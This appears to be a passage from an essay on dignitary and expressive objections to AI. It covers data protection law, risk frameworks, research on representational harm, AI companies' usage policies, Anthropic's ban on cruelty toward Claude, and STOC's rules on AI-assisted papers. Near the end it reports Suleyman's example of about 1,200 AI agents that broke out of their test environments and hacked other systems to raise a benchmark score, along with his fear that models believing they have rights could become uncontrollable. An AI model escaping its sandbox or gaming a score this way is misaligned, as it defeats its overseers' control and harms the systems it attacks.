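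Europe's older data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), comes nearer to giving people a right to a human decision. Article 22 protects people from decisions made solely by automated means if these have legal or similarly serious effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that other laws authorise. Under the first two, a person can still ask for human intervention, give her side and contest the result. In 2023 the EU's highest court closed one gap in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily, even if a bank employee signs the refusal.

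The law professor Aziz Huq argued in 2020 that people might be better served by a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. His case is good if Article 22 is meant to prevent mistakes, but weaker if it is meant to give an applicant somebody who answers to her. Article 22 doesn't settle which purpose it has, and a reviewer who glances at her file and confirms the result arguably serves neither. Britain, which kept a version of Article 22 after leaving the EU, loosened it in a 2025 law. The Commission's November 2025 proposals would let companies use the exception for contracts even where a person could have made the decision.

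The Council of Europe, a human rights body with more members than the EU, opened an AI treaty for signature in September 2024. Countries that join must take measures to respect human dignity and individual autonomy. The treaty's explanatory report warns against dehumanising people or reducing them to "mere data points", which fairly describes how the housing applicant feels. But every program that scores people treats them as data points in some sense, and so does a census. The treaty leaves each country to decide which cases go too far, so critics can cite it but can't be sure their objection will succeed.

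In the United States, many organisations follow the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which treats a risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be. This definition suits a program that might misdiagnose patients, but it fits expressive wrongs badly. If using a program shows contempt, the wrong is complete on the day an office adopts it, so there is no later event to assess. NIST does tell organisations to document risks they cannot measure, and warns them not to assume that such risks are low. An office could therefore record that applicants may feel despised without doing anything about it.

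Politics can also change which harms these frameworks include. In July 2025 the White House recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

Researchers have not supplied a better definition. Diberardino and colleagues found that most articles about the harms of algorithms never define harm, and that even some that borrow Feinberg's definition blur his distinction between harms and wrongs. They think blurring it may understate what companies owe people, because someone who has been wronged usually has a stronger claim to a remedy than someone who has only been harmed. They also mention Anna Lauren Hoffmann's category of "dignitary" harm, an affront to a person's self-respect. A risk framework could include dignitary harm as a heading, but an assessor would still need to know what to look for.

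### Measuring demeaning outputs

Research on representational harm comes closest to providing a metric. This is harm a system does through how it depicts people rather than through what it gives or denies them. An image program that labels a photograph of a Black couple as apes does this kind of harm even if nobody loses a job or a loan.

In a 2023 paper on programs that tag images, Jared Katzman and colleagues distinguished four types of representational harm and five approaches to measuring whether such programs are fair. The types and approaches did not match one to one, so a researcher's score does not by itself show which harm she measured. Katzman and colleagues also found that reducing one type of harm can conflict with reducing another. For example, if a company stops its program from tagging gender, the program will no longer label a woman as a man, but women may become harder to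 find in a collection of photographs of engineers.

Jennifer Chien and David Danks objected in 2024 that the usual definitions focused too much on behaviour. A demeaning output can change what people believe and feel before it changes what they do, so they proposed measuring beliefs and feelings too, with help from experts in fields such as psychology. These measures are closer to what victims complain of, but they could miss harm to people who are so used to contempt that they no longer feel it. Diberardino and colleagues make a similar point about interests, which is that people who have adapted to bad conditions may not see that they are worse off.

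Later work has tried to separate the act from its effect. Emily Corvi and colleagues (2025) used the philosopher J. L. Austin's theory of speech acts, which distinguishes what a speaker does in saying something, such as insulting a person, from what happens as a result. They treat the system's behaviour as the act and the representational harm as its result. This makes the terms clearer but places the harm in the consequences, whereas Anderson and Pildes thought an act could express contempt even if nobody noticed. These harms are also hard to measure in practice. Emma Harvey and colleagues (2025) interviewed twelve people whose work involves measuring them in language models, and reported that the interviewees often couldn't use the published tests, sometimes because the tests didn't fit their system.

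A good test of this kind can help a company stop its program from insulting people, but it applies only to the program's output. Most expressive objections to AI are about the choice to use a program at all. A program that tells 400 people they have lost their jobs could pass every such test, and the staff could still object that their managers had avoided them.

### Sorting the companies' prohibitions

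AI companies write rules for far more users than most regulators deal with, and they can enforce those rules by closing accounts. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that the company banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. Anthropic's current *Usage Policy* gives its purpose as preventing "real-world harm", and most of its rules fit that description. The bans on weapons, malware and instructions for self-harm are based on the consequences of those uses. Other bans, such as those on discrimination and predatory lending, concern fairness.

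A few rules in Anthropic's usage policy are harder to explain as ways to prevent harm or unfairness. Users may not celebrate a person's suffering, trivialise animal cruelty, or present someone's weight as a measure of their worth. These rules are about attitudes, though Anthropic could defend them by pointing to the harm such material does to readers. Anthropic also forbids sexually explicit content, including erotic stories an adult writes for herself, but gives no reason in the policy. The reason could be a view about sex, the difficulty of keeping such content from children, or concern for the company's reputation.

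Anthropic's rule against submitting AI-assisted work "without proper permission or attribution" comes closest to protecting a good. It lets others, such as a teacher or the Nebula Awards, decide whether to allow chatbots in the work submitted to them, so Anthropic does not have to know what an essay or a novel is for.

When a customer uses Anthropic's models for high-risk purposes, such as recommending a medical treatment, rejecting a job applicant or grading an exam that determines admission, a qualified person must review the recommendation and have the power to change it. The person affected must also know that AI was involved. But nobody has to review the decision before a customer pays an insurance claim in full or grants a public benefit, where the law allows this. The exemption makes sense if the aim is to prevent harm, since someone who gets everything she asked for can't complain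 of a bad result, but it would make no sense if people were owed a human decision. They could then object even to a good result, as did the student who got an A for an essay she thought nobody had read.

Criminal justice is an exception to this pattern. Anthropic forbids using its models to make or suggest decisions about arrest, sentencing or parole, even if a human reviews them. Someone who thinks a defendant is entitled to a human judge would support this ban, but so would someone worried about bias where a mistake deprives people of their freedom.

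Anthropic's ban on emotion recognition is stricter than the EU's in that it is not limited to workplaces and schools or to biometric data, so it should cover the program that reads staff emails. But it is looser in that the same section permits analysis that people have agreed to, which appears to let an employer go ahead once its staff have signed a form. Sandel's question about the peasant applies to these staff too, since they may have signed because they needed the job.

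OpenAI's October 2025 policies resemble the EU's ban more closely, forbidding emotion recognition at work and in education except for medical or safety reasons. They also ban academic dishonesty, as one of several uses that interfere with people's ability to get an education or reach essential services. This identifies a good but doesn't explain how cheating diminishes it. Both companies' rules on high-stakes decisions call for human review, as do Google's. Google's December 2024 policy also forbids passing off AI content as purely human work to deceive. It allows exceptions when substantial public benefits outweigh the harm, an explicitly consequentialist test.

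None of the three companies forbids a use on the stated ground that it degrades friendship, grading or condolence. For example, someone who openly has a chatbot write all his letters to friends breaks no rule. When the companies' rules do protect such goods, they usually ban deception or require a person to take part.

### Cruelty to a program

Anthropic has made one rule that seems to be almost entirely about expression. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced on October 8 a policy change addressing abusive behaviour towards its models. Since November 12, the policy has banned "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards them. The ban is the last item in a list that otherwise covers cruelty to people and animals, such as bullying and sharing intimate images without consent.

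Anthropic says its ban on abusive or cruel behavior toward Claude applies only when "users repeatedly act cruelly toward our models, with no discernible purpose", as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model*. Ordinary frustration, dark fiction, and testing and research are exempt. Claude enforces the ban mainly by ending the conversation, according to *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* (Sood, 2026). The policy doesn't specifically mention banning people for cruelty, though Anthropic's general power to suspend accounts would cover it.

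The company has said less about its reasons. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic bans 'cruel' behaviour against its Claude AI* (2026) points out that the policy does not explicitly cite "model welfare", the idea that an AI system might have interests that matter morally. Yet the means of enforcement is Claude's ability to end conversations, which Anthropic described in August 2025 as part of "exploratory work on potential model welfare", according to *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won't Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026).

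SmarterArticles' *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude* (2026) suggests three parties the rule might protect: the model, the user's own character, and everyone else, including people the user will talk to later and future models trained on records of how people treated earlier ones. If the model can suffer, the rule is an ordinary one against hurting others. If the rule is meant to protect the user's character, it resembles Kant's argument that people who are cruel to animals become hard towards other people. That prediction would need evidence. It also fits poorly with the exemption for dark fiction, unless people learn cruelty only from scenes they don't regard as fiction.

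A fourth possibility is that needless cruelty is wrong for what it expresses, even if it hurts nobody and leaves the user unchanged. The emphasis on purpose fits this view well. A novelist and a bully might type the same sentence, but Anthropic forbids only the bully's use, much as Anderson and Pildes would judge an act together with the reason for it. But cruelty that hurts no one is what Feinberg called a free-floating evil, and a company can more easily justify refusing to host it than a state can justify punishing it.

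The rule has most of the parts a workable rule needs. The sign of a violation is a long run of abusive messages, Claude makes the first decision, and the remedy is quick and barely inconveniences the user. But the rule doesn't name the good it protects, which matters in borderline cases. Suppose a man insults Claude for an hour every evening because it calms him down and makes him gentler with his children. His relief is a poor excuse if the rule protects the model, but he may be doing the right thing if it protects his family. Anthropic would have to decide what the rule is for before anyone could say whether he has a "discernible purpose" of the relevant kind. For now it can avoid the question by acting only in extreme cases.

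Precaution is also a reasonable defence of the ban. If there is even a small chance that the model can suffer, and the ban stops people only from doing something pointless, being careful sacrifices very little. The defence gets weaker as the precautions become more burdensome.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, thinks the drawbacks are already serious. His *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (2026), published three weeks before Anthropic announced the ban, argues that AI systems do not feel anything and that companies must not train them to act as though they do. He mainly criticizes the document Anthropic calls Claude's constitution, which it uses in training and which describes Claude's moral status as uncertain. He fears that a system that believes it may have rights will be impossible to control. When an interviewer asked after the ban whether Microsoft would try to protect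 its AI's feelings in a similar way, he answered, "No. Not while I'm around," according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings*.

Suleyman's best argument is that Claude's expressions of uncertainty about its moral status are not evidence of whether it can suffer, because Anthropic trains Claude on a text that calls that status uncertain. He is right, and the same goes for the 15 to 20 percent chance of being conscious that, according to Goa, one Claude model gave itself. But the fact that this testimony is worthless is not evidence that Claude can't suffer or isn't conscious. Suleyman himself accepts that the science of consciousness is unsettled, which is hard to reconcile with his flat statement that AI systems are not conscious.

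His warning about control is a prediction, and his main example does not support it very well. He describes about 1,200 AI agents that broke out of their test environments and hacked into other systems while trying to raise their score on a benchmark, and he asks readers to imagine that the agents had also believed they had rights. The episode shows that agents can be dangerous without that belief, but it doesn't show how much more dangerous the belief would make them.

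The warning concerns what companies tell their models, so it doesn't rule out the ban, which concerns what users do. A company could forbid cruelty to protect its users' characters, have a separate filter end abusive conversations, and never mention welfare in training. Anthropic chose to have Claude end them, which requires training Claude to recognise and respond to abuse of itself, and Suleyman could fairly object to that training.

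### Disclosure and required human acts

Requiring disclosure is the simplest way to protect a good without defining what degrades it. Anthropic requires businesses to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot, and the AI Act has a similar rule. Recipients can then apply their own standards, as the Vanderbilt students did, although the students still did not get the sympathy they wanted.

A rule can go further and require a person to do something, as in England, where a teacher must read all of a student's work and decide the mark. The person may treat the required act as a formality, so it should be hard to perform without the good it is meant to protect. Requiring a teacher to explain the mark to the student for five minutes is better than requiring a signature on a form, which the teacher can give without opening the essay.

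The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, adopted a rule of this kind for its 2027 meeting. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important open questions without understanding the questions or the area, and that some authors might then be unable to answer basic questions about their own results. The committee let everyone, including reviewers, use AI rather than banning it, and asked them to disclose how they used it.

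STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require each paper to come with a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the problem, the main ideas of the proof and how the work relates to earlier research. Authors may prepare the slides with AI, but a listed author has to give the talk and appear on screen. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. If no video arrives, the paper counts as withdrawn.

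The committee named a modest good, a meeting where researchers can learn from people who understand what they are presenting, and chose a sign of that understanding. It therefore did not have to decide the larger question of whether AI degrades mathematics. The rule passes the hired-human test because it would apply equally to an author whose co-author had done all the work. It also allows a correct and important proof that a program found, as long as somebody has worked to understand it. An author could still read out a script that a program wrote, and since the talk is recorded, no one can interrupt with a question. A live interview would be harder to fake, but the committee wanted something it could manage for every submission.

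The other changes mainly concerned the number of submissions. STOC received about 800 in each of the previous two years, and the committee expected between 1,200 and 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules. It limited each author to five papers. STOC's public list later showed 1,665 submissions, more than the committee had expected, though there might have been even more without the limit. The committee calls all of these measures experiments and plans to learn from them.

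### Side effects of a remedy

Cohen warned that regulating organ sales can ease one ethical objection while making another worse. STOC's rules carry the same risk. The committee removed anonymity to make authors stand behind their work, but reviewers may now be kinder to a paper with a famous name on it. A talk also favours confident speakers of English, although reviewers are supposed to ignore production quality and STOC's *Call for Papers* lets authors ask for exceptions. If a conference rejected good proofs because their authors spoke haltingly, it would be protecting its discussions at the expense of fairness to those authors.

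Requiring a human act has a similar effect wherever people's time is short. If housing staff have to read every file, the longer wait most hurts families with nowhere else to stay. A legislature can reduce these side effects by funding the staff time it requires or by requiring less of it. The manager's telephone call to a dead worker's family takes perhaps half an hour and doesn't delay anyone's housing.
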